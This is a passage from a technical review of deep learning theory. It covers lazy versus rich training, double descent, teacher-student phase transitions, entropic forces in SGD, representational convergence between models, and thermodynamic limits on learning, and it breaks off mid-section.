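where c is a fixed multiplier and w starts at 1, so f starts at 0. Suppose training has to raise f to 3. With c = 1, w must grow from 1 to 2. With c = 100, it only has to reach 1.015. The slope of f with respect to w doubles in the first case and hardly changes in the second, so the second network behaves almost exactly as if f were a straight-line function of w.

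Width has a similar effect. Networks typically divide the summed output of a layer of n units by √n, which keeps the output at a reasonable size when the units start with random signs. If all n units shift together, each needs to contribute only about 1/√n more to change the output by 1. That is 0.01 for 10,000 units, and it goes to zero as the layer gets wider. If the sum is divided by n instead, each unit has to change by about 1 at any width.

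Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. In lazy training, the hidden features stay practically where they started, and the network learns by combining them differently. A fixed function then governs training:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the network's output on input x with respect to its weights. The neural tangent kernel K measures how much a weight update that raises the output on x also raises it on x′. Because K doesn't change during training, training is mathematically a form of linear regression, and researchers can accurately predict how well the network will do on new data.

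Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment that shows both kinds of training at a finite width. A network with 200 hidden units learned to copy a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions used by the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved, so the network's features stayed nearly the same as the random ones it started with.

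Lazy networks often need far more data than real ones, so most researchers don't consider them a good model of ordinary training. They may be a better model of fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing network a little further. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are close to the lazy limit during fine-tuning.

Depth involves a similar choice. The residual stream changes smoothly from layer to layer if each layer's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of layers, but moves like a random walk if the contribution is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Transformers trained in these two ways reach different solutions, and it isn't clear which limit is more useful to study.

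### When labels become separate directions

We can know that training is rich without knowing which features a network will learn. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026, first posted in 2025) answered this question for one family of tasks in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*.

Suppose a network must classify images of digits as odd or even and as small or large. The table shows two ways four hidden units can represent these properties.

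| Digit | Units for odd, even, small, large | One unit per combination |
|---|---|---|
| odd and small | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| even and small | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| odd and large | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| even and large | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In the middle column, going from odd to even always changes the activations by (−1, 1, 0, 0). In the last column, the change is (−1, 1, 0, 0) for small digits but (0, 0, −1, 1) for large ones, and these two directions are perpendicular. Wang and colleagues compare the arrangements using the parallelism score, which is the average cosine similarity between such changes. It is 1 for the first arrangement, which they call abstract, and 0 for the second. A linear probe can read both labels perfectly from either arrangement, so decoding accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

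They proved that with ReLU units and a small penalty on the squared weights, every network with the lowest possible loss has an abstract representation. This is because abstract representations need smaller weights. For example, suppose there is one image per combination, and the four inputs are perpendicular and have length 1. When both arrangements fit the labels exactly with the smallest weights possible, the squared weights and biases add up to about 8.8 for the abstract arrangement and 10.1 for the other.

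The proof needs several conditions:

- Every combination of labels is equally common.
- The hidden layer has at least two units per label.
- The inputs for different combinations are uncorrelated, or the parts of the input that line up with the labels are at least as strong as the parts that don't.

When the last condition fails, an abstract representation is no longer guaranteed. The result also holds for several other activation functions, including tanh, in the limit of a very wide hidden layer.

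The theorem is about the best possible networks and doesn't prove that gradient descent finds them, though it did find them in the simulations, where the parallelism score rose to nearly 1. A bigger restriction is that the training labels are exactly the variables the network ends up separating, so the theory explains how a network arranges variables it is trained to output, but not how it might discover unlabelled ones.

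### Renormalisation and overfitting

Another old puzzle is why large networks don't overfit more. The error on new data often peaks when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, at which point it can fit all the noise in its data. The error then falls again as models get larger, a pattern researchers call double descent.

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, explain the peak using linear regression with N features and P examples. Training minimises the average squared error plus a ridge penalty λ‖w‖². With limited data, the correlations between features in the training set differ randomly from the true ones. On average, these fluctuations have the same effect on what the model learns as using the true correlations with a larger penalty κ:

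κ = λ / (1 − (N/P)D(κ))

where D(κ) is the average of v/(v + κ) over the variances v along the principal directions of the data. Physicists call this renormalisation. They average over the fine details of a system and account for them by changing the value of a few parameters.

The simplest case has no penalty and features that all have a variance of 1. Then D(κ) = 1/(1 + κ), and the equation becomes κ(1 − (N/P)/(1 + κ)) = 0. The solution is κ = 0 when there are fewer features than examples, and κ = N/P − 1 when there are more. In the second case, the model behaves as if it had a penalty. With twice as many features as examples, κ is 1, and on average the model learns each weight at half its true size.

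For 100 examples, the table shows the resulting error on new data, excluding the noise in the new answers. The squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the noise variance is 0.1.

| Number of features | 50 | 90 | 110 | 150 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective penalty κ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Error on new data | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The formula gives an infinite error at exactly 100 features. With more features, the effective penalty dampens the noise and the error falls, but never back to 0.10. The error eventually rises again because the penalty also shrinks the true pattern. This simple case explains why overfitting decreases past the peak, but not why larger models are better.

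The results are more useful when a few directions in the data vary a lot and most vary little, as in many real datasets. Roughly, the model learns the directions whose variance is well above κ and misses those well below it. If there is almost no explicit penalty and the variances fall off as k^(−b), with b above 1, then κ falls as P^(−b). For b = 1.5, ten times as much data lowers κ by a factor of about 32. The error then falls as a power of the amount of data, much like the scaling laws that researchers measure in language models.

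The theory also predicts that error on new data, including the noise, is (κ/λ)² times the training error. With half as many features as examples, all of variance 1, and a penalty of λ = 0.5, κ is about 0.71, so the error on new data is twice the training error. Researchers can estimate κ from the training set alone, so they can make this prediction without knowing the true pattern.

The paper appeared in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* in 2026. *ChatGPT, Claude und Co*, an article in the German magazine *Spektrum*, announced in its headline that the paper had solved a puzzle about language models. The headline goes too far, although the article does explain that the model is simplified. The paper covers models that are linear in their trainable weights, including lazy networks. Their features are fixed before training, whereas language models learn their features during training.

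### How much data a network needs

How much data it takes to learn features is a harder question, and physicists have worked on versions of it for about four decades. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) answer it for a fully trainable nonlinear network in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, which *Physical Review X* published in July 2026. Co-author Rudy Skerk told the Trieste newspaper Primorski dnevnik that the work explains how much data such networks need to work effectively.

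These models use a teacher and a student. The teacher is a network with random weights that labels random inputs, with some noise. The student has the same architecture and learns from those examples. It is also given the noise level and the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn. It predicts by averaging over all settings of the weights, counting those that explain the data better more heavily. No training method given the same information can do better on average, so the student's error is a lower limit.

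Suppose the inputs have 200 dimensions and the hidden layer has 100 units, so there are 20,000 weights between them. The theory applies when the number of examples is proportional to the square of the input dimension, which is 40,000 here, and is therefore comparable to the number of weights.

With too little data, the student learns only an approximation made of linear and quadratic terms. A general quadratic function of 200 inputs has 20,100 squared and product terms, few enough to learn from this much data. There are about 1.35 million cubic terms, far too many to learn separately, so their effect looks like noise. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase because the student's error doesn't depend on the detailed distribution of the teacher's hidden weights. The student's features do adapt to the task, but none of its hidden units matches one of the teacher's.

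Above a critical amount of data, the student's units start to line up with the teacher's, a phase transition the paper calls specialisation. This alignment lets the student fit the cubic and higher terms without learning them one by one, because the same 20,000 weights determine them all. The transition is especially abrupt for tanh, which has no quadratic part. The error stays flat as the data increase and then suddenly drops.

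Units with a larger effect on the output specialise first. In one test with tanh, the teacher's output weights came in two sizes. The student recovered the units with larger output weights first, and the others only when the number of examples reached about five times the square of the input dimension (200,000 examples for 200 inputs). If the output weights vary continuously, there is a continuous series of transitions.

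Training can fail to find the specialised solution even when there is enough data. Barbier and colleagues trained students from random starting weights with Adam, a variant of SGD, and with a slower sampling method. When the teacher's output weights took only one or a few values, both methods quickly got close to the universal solution and stuck there. The time to escape grew exponentially with the input dimension. For output weights drawn from a bell curve, the tests were inconclusive.

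Making the student wider reduced its error but didn't help it to specialise. With ReLU units, Adam got stuck at about twice the error of the universal solution. A student with five times as many hidden units as the teacher reached about 1.2 times the universal solution's error, as the theory predicts for an average of five separate solutions. A network that gets stuck before it specialises can predict fairly well, but a researcher who examined its units one by one would not find the mechanism that produced the data.

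The theory extends to deeper networks, where later layers need more data to specialise and deeper teachers are harder to learn. But it covers fewer activation functions as depth increases. With two hidden layers the function can't have a quadratic part, and with three or more it can't have a linear part either, which rules out the standard choices. The derivation also relies on the replica method, a physics technique that is usually correct but not rigorous. The predictions matched the simulations well, but Barbier and colleagues aren't sure that the formula is exact for functions with a quadratic part, such as ReLU.

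The theory also did well on real inputs, which were downsized images of handwritten digits, except when data were scarce. However, a random teacher network still generated the target outputs, so the task itself was not realistic.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a single science, which they call learning mechanics. Their evidence includes solvable models, infinite limits, simple empirical laws such as scaling laws, and methods that separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate from the rest of training. They also cite the fact that very different networks often behave alike.

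They want the theory to start from the equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can prove wrong. It would deal mainly with averages and other coarse quantities, since a theory as detailed as the network itself would be useless. Mechanistic interpretability would supply the detail by identifying particular mechanisms in particular networks. A theory of training could also give interpretability firmer foundations, for example by explaining why features form.

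For modular addition, theorists derived the waves that interpretability researchers had found, which shows how this might work. But Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or hand-made cases, which are often the networks that interpretability researchers understand best. The two fields may therefore have less common ground than modular addition suggests.

They defend the programme against two common objections, that deep learning is too complex for a fundamental theory to be possible and that such a theory wouldn't matter. Part of their answer to the first is that theorists know the exact equations of training and have a complete record of the network. They also compare infinite-width theory to the ideal gas law, which assumes infinitely many particles but works for real gases.

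Lillicrap and Kording's objection to comparisons with gases applies here too, because a trained network holds so many arbitrary facts. Learning mechanics partly avoids it by leaving such facts out, though it could still predict how quickly a network learns facts in general or how many it can store. But if most of what people want explained about a language model depends on the particular facts it has learned, interpretability would still have to provide much of the explanation, even if a theory of averages succeeded.

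The structure of real data is a harder problem. Most of the solved models assume random inputs or simple labels, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that real data has been hard to describe simply. They also say that each nonlinear model covers only part of how networks learn, and that no framework unites these models. Huang and Deng raise a similar concern about early work that compared a deep network's loss to the energy of a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnet. That work assumed, among other things, that certain variables are independent, which nobody has verified for practical networks.

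Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, but they cite two exceptions: scaling laws, which help developers decide how to allocate computing power, and rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones. They also argue that governments will find it hard to regulate systems that nobody can describe clearly. A theory could plausibly help with questions such as how much a model will improve with more data. Its value for safety is less clear, because safety concerns are often about rare failures, and they favour a theory that accurately predicts average behaviour over one that gives guarantees about the worst case.

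## Entropic forces and how training noise selects a solution

The exact solutions for deep linear networks assume that the weights move continuously down the gradient of the loss, but SGD takes finite steps based on random batches. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) argues that the finite step size and the randomness of the batches act like an extra term in the loss. When many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, this term can determine which of them training reaches.

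### The penalty in a finite step

The loss θ² has slope 2θ. One step of gradient descent from θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to θ = 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. Continuous descent, which updates the slope at every instant, would reach e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.819 in the same time. The discrete step goes farther because it uses the starting slope throughout.

We can then ask which loss a continuous descent would have to follow to land where the step does. Let g be the slope of the original loss ℓ, and let H be the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes from place to place. Over a time η, a continuous descent on a slightly different loss φ moves the weights by approximately

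−η∇φ + (η²/2)Hg

The gradient step moves them by −ηg. The two agree if ∇φ = g + (η/2)Hg. Since the slope of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, this means

φ = ℓ + (η/4)‖g‖²

In the example, φ is 1.1θ², and a continuous descent on it reaches e^(−0.22) = 0.803.

SGD uses a different batch at each step, so Ziyin and colleagues average over batches:

F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) E‖g_B‖²

Here g_B is the slope computed from batch B, and E is the average over batches. Other researchers had already derived this formula. Ziyin and colleagues mainly add an account of how its second term interacts with a network's symmetries. The formula omits terms in η² and higher, so it becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows.

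Ziyin and colleagues call F the entropic loss, its second term an effective entropy, and the push from that term an entropic force. In physics, an entropic force comes from statistics rather than energy. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have many more ways to be coiled than straight.

The term is an entropy only by analogy. It is a squared slope at one setting of the weights, so it doesn't count states or measure the spread of a probability distribution. Huang and Deng describe a thermodynamic treatment of SGD that instead uses the Shannon entropy of the distribution of weights. The effective entropy also has the opposite sign to S in the free energy E − TS, so SGD tends to reduce it, whereas a higher S is favourable.

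### Two weights and one function

The smallest useful example is the network f(x) = uwx, with correct answers equal to 4x plus some noise. Every pair of weights with uw = 4 computes the same function and has the same loss. If r = uwx − y is the error on an example, the slopes with respect to u and w are 2rwx and 2rux. Their squares add up to

4r²x²(u² + w²)

The errors are the same for every pair with uw = 4, so only the last factor differs.

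| Weights (u, w) | (8, 0.5) | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product uw | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| u² + w² | 64.25 | 17 | 8 | 17 |

With x² = 1, an average squared error of 1, batches of one example and η = 0.01, the penalty is 0.17 at (4, 1) and 0.08 at (2, 2). Noise therefore pushes the weights towards the balanced pair.

This network is simple enough to check without the approximation. Multiplying out one SGD step on a single example shows that it changes the imbalance u² − w² by a factor of exactly

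1 − 4η²r²x²

At (4, 1) the imbalance is 15. If every error is 1 or −1, each step reduces the imbalance by 0.04%, so it halves in about 1,700 steps. In continuous descent the imbalance never changes, so the starting weights determine the solution. For example, a network that starts with positive weights and an imbalance of 15 ends at (4, 1). Noise gradually reduces the influence of the starting weights.

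The force vanishes when the error r is zero for every example. If the answers contain no noise, this happens once uw = 4, and the weights then stay where they are on the curve. The same is true of a larger network that has memorised every noisy label. Training on the full dataset at every step also removes the force at the minimum, because the slopes from different examples cancel.

The force also acts slowly. Cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the halving time from about 1,700 steps to about 170,000. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, point out that the order of two limits therefore matters. The effect remains if training runs to completion at each learning rate before the rate shrinks, but disappears if the learning rate goes to zero first, as in lazy training. Whether the effect appears in a real training run depends on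 the run's length, learning rate and noise.

### Broken symmetries and balanced gradients

Multiplying u by any positive number and dividing w by it is a continuous symmetry, because the change can be arbitrarily small. Reversing the signs of both weights is a discrete symmetry. The penalty breaks the continuous symmetry but preserves the discrete one, since (2, 2) and (−2, −2) have the same penalty.

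Ziyin and colleagues prove more generally that a continuous symmetry of the loss survives in the entropic loss across a range of learning rates and weight penalties only if it leaves the length of the weight vector unchanged, as rotations do. Discrete symmetries that preserve lengths and angles, such as swapping two hidden units, always survive. These results assume the same learning rate for every weight. Adam scales each weight's step separately, which can break even rotational symmetries.

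A ReLU network has a rescaling symmetry between any two layers, and breaking it leads to a condition on their gradients. At any local minimum of the entropic loss,

η(E‖gᵢ‖² − E‖gⱼ‖²) = 4γ(‖Wᵢ‖² − ‖Wⱼ‖²)

where gᵢ is the batch gradient for layer i, Wᵢ is its weight matrix and γ is the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, all layers have the same average squared gradient. With weight decay and no noise, they have weights of the same total size. Ordinary training falls somewhere in between. A similar condition holds for the weights going into and out of each hidden unit.

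In the two-weight network, balanced gradients and balanced weights happen to give the same solution. They give different solutions if the network also receives an irrelevant input with variance 3, while the useful input has variance 1. The irrelevant input adds noise to the first layer's gradients but not to the second's. Gradient balance then requires w² = 4u², which gives u = 1.41 and w = 2.83, whereas weight decay still selects u = w = 2.

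Ziyin and colleagues compare gradient balance to equipartition, the physical law that energy in a system at equilibrium spreads evenly over its motions. Whether the gradients are spread evenly across layers depends on the activation function. If units raised their input to the power d, each layer's squared gradient would be d times that of the next. With squared activations and ten layers, the first layer's squared gradient would be 512 times the last layer's.

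### Tests in trained networks

Ziyin and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on images of handwritten digits, using noisy labels generated by another ReLU network. The gradients of different layers and units became more balanced as the effective entropy fell. The balance was unrelated to the loss, as expected if it develops among solutions that fit equally well. Four-layer networks and a simple attention network behaved similarly.

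They also trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 100 passes through the data, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 after that. When it dropped to 0.01, the gradients grew. This fits the entropic loss, in which a lower learning rate weakens the penalty on gradients, but would be surprising if smaller steps simply let a network settle closer to a minimum. The drop to 0.001 had little effect, which they attribute to the penalty already being weak.

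The entropic loss is not the only possible explanation for the increase, although they say it is. Smaller steps also let training enter steeper regions where larger steps would be unstable, an effect of the higher-order terms their analysis omits. The run also used momentum and weight decay. The result supports the predicted direction of the change but does not test its size.

The theory also addresses a disagreement about sharpness (how steeply the loss curves upward around a solution). Many studies found that SGD leads to flat solutions, while others found that sharpness rises during training. Ziyin and colleagues calculate that either can happen, depending on the data. Suppose a two-layer linear network has to copy two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. If both outputs are equally noisy, the penalty selects the flattest solution, with a total sharpness of 8. If the noise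 variance is 1 for one output and 0.01 for the other, the penalty selects a solution with a sharpness of about 19, although the flattest solution fits equally well. This happens because large weights leading to the less noisy output add little gradient noise but increase sharpness.

In experiments on such networks, more uneven noise did produce sharper solutions. But in one run, sharpness kept rising late in training while the effective entropy also rose, contrary to the first-order theory. Ziyin and colleagues attribute this to higher-order effects, which become stronger as the loss gets steeper.

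### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If noise erases the influence of the starting weights, separately trained networks might end up with the same internal representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that capable models converge on a statistical model of the reality behind their data. For example, a language model given captions and a vision model given the matching photographs would arrange the items in similar ways. The paper attributes this convergence to larger models, training on many tasks and a bias towards simple solutions.

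Ziyin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for what they call embedded deep linear networks:

f(x) = M₁W_D…W₁M₂x

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ to W_D, while M₁ and M₂ stay fixed and represent the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. They can also receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs, as a crude model of captions and photographs. According to the theorem, every hidden layer of one network still matches every hidden layer of the other, apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale.

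It requires that

- the fixed matrices and the input transformations are invertible;
- the correct answers are a linear function of the original inputs plus noise that is independent of them and affects every output;
- every layer is wide enough to represent that function;
- there is no weight decay;
- both networks reach a global minimum of the entropic loss, in the limit of a small learning rate.

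Most networks that minimise the ordinary loss do not match in this way. Inserting any invertible matrix after one layer and undoing it in the next distorts the hidden representation without changing the output.

A two-layer example shows what the penalty does. Two networks must output x₁ and x₂, with equal noise on both. Network A receives (x₁, x₂) and network B receives (9x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Up to a rotation, the hidden activations are as follows.

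| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by noise | (x₁, x₂) | (2.53x₁, 2.53x₂) |
| Selected by weight decay | (x₁, x₂) | (3x₁, x₂) |

With training noise, B's first layer undoes the distortion of its input, and only the overall scale differs from A's, but part of the distortion remains with weight decay.

Ziyin and Chuang list six things that break the perfect match: weight decay, continuous descent, different transformations of the labels, getting stuck before the global minimum, inputs with information that the other network lacks, and solutions too sharp for training to reach. Several of these are common in practice. The match also fails if the remaining error depends on the input, as it generally would when a linear network learns a nonlinear task.

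In one test, Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on handwritten digits, after scrambling one network's images with a random matrix. Every pair of layers became almost perfectly aligned, in both linear and tanh networks. In smaller networks, strong weight decay removed the alignment, as predicted. Two large vision transformers were also partly aligned, but both had trained on the same photographs, so their similarity is weak evidence that noise caused the alignment.

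*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks trained on different kinds of data can also align, up to a rotation, without noise. The proof assumes that each kind of data is a rendering of the same hidden states, with no two states rendered alike, and that the best solutions to the training objective differ only by rotations. Alignment between two networks is therefore not enough to show that an entropic force caused it.

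### How much real models converge

The theorem defines alignment strictly, requiring the dot products between all pairs of inputs to agree up to a single constant. A common measure of this is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 for a perfect match. Ziyin and Chuang say real models typically score around 0.2.

Even modest values may be inflated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA rises with the width of the models even when their representations are unrelated. It is about 0.5 for two sets of 1,024 independent random vectors with 1,024 dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs and so more chances of a high score.

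To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which image went with which caption and recalculated the best match many times. They used the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a new zero. If that percentile is 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

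| Similarity measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Procrustes distance measures how well one representation fits another after a rotation. A local measure counts only how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry.

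You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the scale of the comparison isn't what matters. They connected all the samples in each model with links of the shortest possible total length, then counted the links two models shared. This measure covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances. It also rose with capability, and across the 204 pairs it correlated at 0.97 with the nearest-neighbour score.

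You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link the more its length differed between the models. When a 10% difference in length cut the credit to about 39%, the scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for links. The trend with capability also weakened, which is more informative because stricter scoring has to lower the scores. As models become more capable, they increasingly agree on which items belong together, but much less on how far apart those items are.

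That is considerably weaker than the theorem, which also predicts agreement on relative distances. Real models violate many of the theorem's assumptions, so the gap doesn't refute it, but the models' partial similarity isn't strong evidence for its mechanism either.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection to all such comparisons. Suppose two models respond in the same way to cats and to foxes seen at dusk. Similarity scores can't determine whether the models represent "cat" and sometimes misapply it, or represent "cat or fox at dusk" and apply it correctly. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Settling it would require studying how the models use the representation in a task.

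### Irreversible training

Ziyin and colleagues trace the loss of information about the starting weights to irreversibility. For example, on the loss θ², a step from θ = 1 with η = 0.1 leads to 0.8, but stepping back uphill using the slope at 0.8 leads to 0.96, not 1. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, May 2026) extends this idea to a broader class of update rules.

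They define four measures of irreversibility and prove that all of them equal (η/4)‖U‖² to leading order, where U is the update direction. For plain gradient descent, U is the slope, so this is the effective entropy again. For the loss θ² at θ = 1, the definitions give these values:

| Measure | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between one step and continuous descent | 0.094 | 0.0099 |
| Gap between one step and two half-steps | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
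| Failure of a backward step to undo a forward step | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| Entropy production | 0.081 | 0.0098 |
| (η/4)‖U‖² | 0.100 | 0.0100 |

Entropy production compares the probability of a step with the probability of its reverse. For SGD, the reverse step often has zero probability, which would make the entropy production infinite. Adding a little artificial noise, rescaling the result and letting the noise shrink to zero gives a finite value. This value is a property of the algorithm and is unrelated to the heat a computer gives off.

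The proof requires the update direction to be the gradient of some function. Gradient descent meets this requirement, but methods such as Adam meet it only under further conditions.

The 2026 paper also warns against treating the learning rate as a temperature, since raising it can reduce fluctuations. In one experiment, a two-layer transformer learned to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, with 5% of the target tokens replaced at random. After 1,000 steps, the researchers multiplied or divided the learning rate by five. Relative to the learning rate, the updates were smaller at the higher rate than at the lower one. A linear model showed the opposite pattern. The researchers attribute this difference to the linear model having only one minimum, around which it fluctuates more at the higher rate, while the transformer can move to a solution with smaller fluctuations. However, they trained both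 models with Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent size, so the size of the updates is only an indirect measure of the gradients in the original theory.

Huang and Deng add that the weights can keep circulating after the loss has levelled off, and some researchers argue that this circulation helps training explore wide valleys. A formula for the average push on the weights doesn't fully describe this motion.

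### Selection without an algorithm

The entropic loss predicts how gradients are shared among layers and units, how large the weights are relative to one another and, in solvable cases, how sharp the solution is. For embedded linear networks it also predicts the hidden representation up to rotation and scale. These predictions mostly distinguish between weight settings that compute the same function. For example, networks with weights (4, 1) and (2, 2) both multiply their input by 4 in two stages, so knowing which one training selects doesn't help us understand the procedure.

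The two XOR networks show the difficulty more clearly because they do follow different procedures. One uses the difference between its inputs and the other uses their sum. Reversing the signs of the weights on the first input, the output weights and the output bias turns one network into the other. On the XOR data, this is a discrete, length-preserving symmetry. If the label noise is symmetric, the two networks have exactly the same effective entropy, so the penalty can't favour either one. In the experiment by Theiss and colleagues, training produced them about equally often.

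The penalty could favour one algorithm over another if their gradients differed in size. To predict which, a researcher would already need to know the candidate algorithms and calculate the penalty for each. The researcher could not infer the algorithm from the penalty alone, because networks with very different mechanisms can have the same average squared gradient.

Entropic forces are also limited as an explanation of modular addition. The labels are exact, so the errors shrink as the network approaches a perfect solution, and the entropic force shrinks with them. Grokking also depended on regularisation, so a theory of noise alone would be incomplete.

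Ziyin and colleagues consider their reliance on exact symmetries a major limitation. Their experiments on networks without such symmetries gave qualitatively similar results, but they do not yet have a theory that explains why.

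## Heat, energy and the thermodynamic limits of learning

The entropic forces in SGD are thermodynamic only by analogy, but other researchers treat a network as a physical object that exchanges real heat with its surroundings. The second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy can't fall on average, then limits how efficiently the network can use energy to learn or compute.

### The cost of erasing a bit

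A stored bit is a physical system with two long-lived states, 0 and 1. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be in either state and a device resets it to 0. The bit's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The surroundings have to gain at least that much entropy to make up for it, so at temperature T they must receive heat of at least

kT ln 2

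At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived it in 1961.

A computation also erases information if its output doesn't determine its input. For a device that keeps only the output, D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, give the minimum cost as

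kT ln 2 × (entropy of the inputs − entropy of the outputs)

with both entropies in bits. For XOR with four equally likely inputs, 2 bits go in and 1 bit comes out, so the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The subtracting and adding networks have the same minimum, because the formula ignores everything between input and output.

D'Ambrosia and colleagues applied the formula to fitting a line through the origin, where only the slope must be learned. Suppose 1,000 data points have 40 bits of entropy each and the slope has 20 bits. The device then erases 39,980 bits, which dissipates at least 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The bound depends almost entirely on how much data the device discards, and the learned slope changes it by only 0.05%. Reversible algorithms, which keep enough information to undo every step, can in principle avoid even this dissipation.

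Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Whitelam (2025), in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, puts the energy needed for one multiplication and addition on a digital chip at about 10⁻¹² joules, some 350 million times the minimum needed to erase a bit. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) notes that Landauer's limit excludes the energy needed to charge and discharge the circuit each time a logic gate switches. Brains also operate well above the limit. Karbowski (2024), in *Information thermodynamics*, cites estimates of about 10⁵ kT to send one bit through a synapse and 5 × 10⁶ kT for a synapse to learn one.

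### A noisy neuron and its teacher

Landauer's limit concerns erasure, but the second law also restricts what a system can learn. Goldt and Seifert (2017), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, studied a single neuron that learns from a teacher. The teacher has fixed random weights and labels each input +1 or −1. The neuron uses these examples to adjust its own weights so that it gives the same labels. Each weight behaves like a particle on a spring, which pulls it towards zero while the examples push it and thermal noise jostles it.

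The information I is the mutual information between the neuron's answer and the correct label of a new input. Its maximum, for a neuron that is never wrong, is one bit, or ln 2 = 0.69 in the natural units used here. Goldt and Seifert proved that, for any one weight,

I ≤ ΔS + ΔQ

where ΔS is the change in the weight's entropy and ΔQ is the heat it releases, in units of kT. They define the efficiency of learning as I / (ΔS + ΔQ), which is therefore at most 1.

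They compared three learning rules:

- **Hebbian:** every example pushes the weights towards the correct answer.
- **Perceptron:** an example pushes the weights only if the neuron would get it wrong.
- **AdaTron:** the same, but the push is stronger the more confident the wrong answer.

Hebbian learning with one weight is simple enough to work out by hand. The examples move the spring's resting point from 0 to ν or −ν, depending on the teacher's sign, where ν is the learning rate. If the resting point moves suddenly, the weight then moves to the new point and releases ν²/2 of heat.

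| Learning rate ν | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Information I | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Entropy change ΔS | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Heat ΔQ | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Efficiency | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

A higher learning rate gives fewer errors, but the heat grows much faster than the information. Raising the learning rate slowly to 3 avoids almost all of this heat because the weight stays close to its resting point, so the efficiency is about 0.99. Of the three rules, Hebbian learning made the fewest errors, but the Perceptron was the most efficient at high learning rates.

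In a large network, each label depends on all the teacher's weights, so an example pushes any one weight in the right direction only slightly more than half the time. The weights therefore keep fluctuating and release heat for as long as training continues. The first bound then allows far more information than the neuron could gain. Goldt and Seifert derived a tighter bound that counts only the excess heat, beyond what maintains these fluctuations. By this measure, all three rules had a maximum efficiency of about 0.2, so this value cannot be used to identify a network's rule. The rules did differ in accuracy and in how they responded to the learning rate. AdaTron, for example, can fail completely if the rate is too high.

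*Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics* (Kobayashi and Dechant, 2026) derives an upper bound on how quickly the weights can gain information about a particular property of the data. The bound is high if changing that property would shift the average gradient by a lot compared with the noise from SGD's random batches. In linear regression with a model that can fit the target, the weights gain information about each input pattern fastest at a time inversely proportional to the pattern's variance, so the rate peaks earlier for patterns with higher variance. This helps explain what a network learns first, but the bound doesn't involve heat.

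### Inference and learning in a physical network

Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, asks what an ideal analogue machine would have to spend. The machine is an ordinary layered network in which springs hold each layer at its correct value. Its energy is

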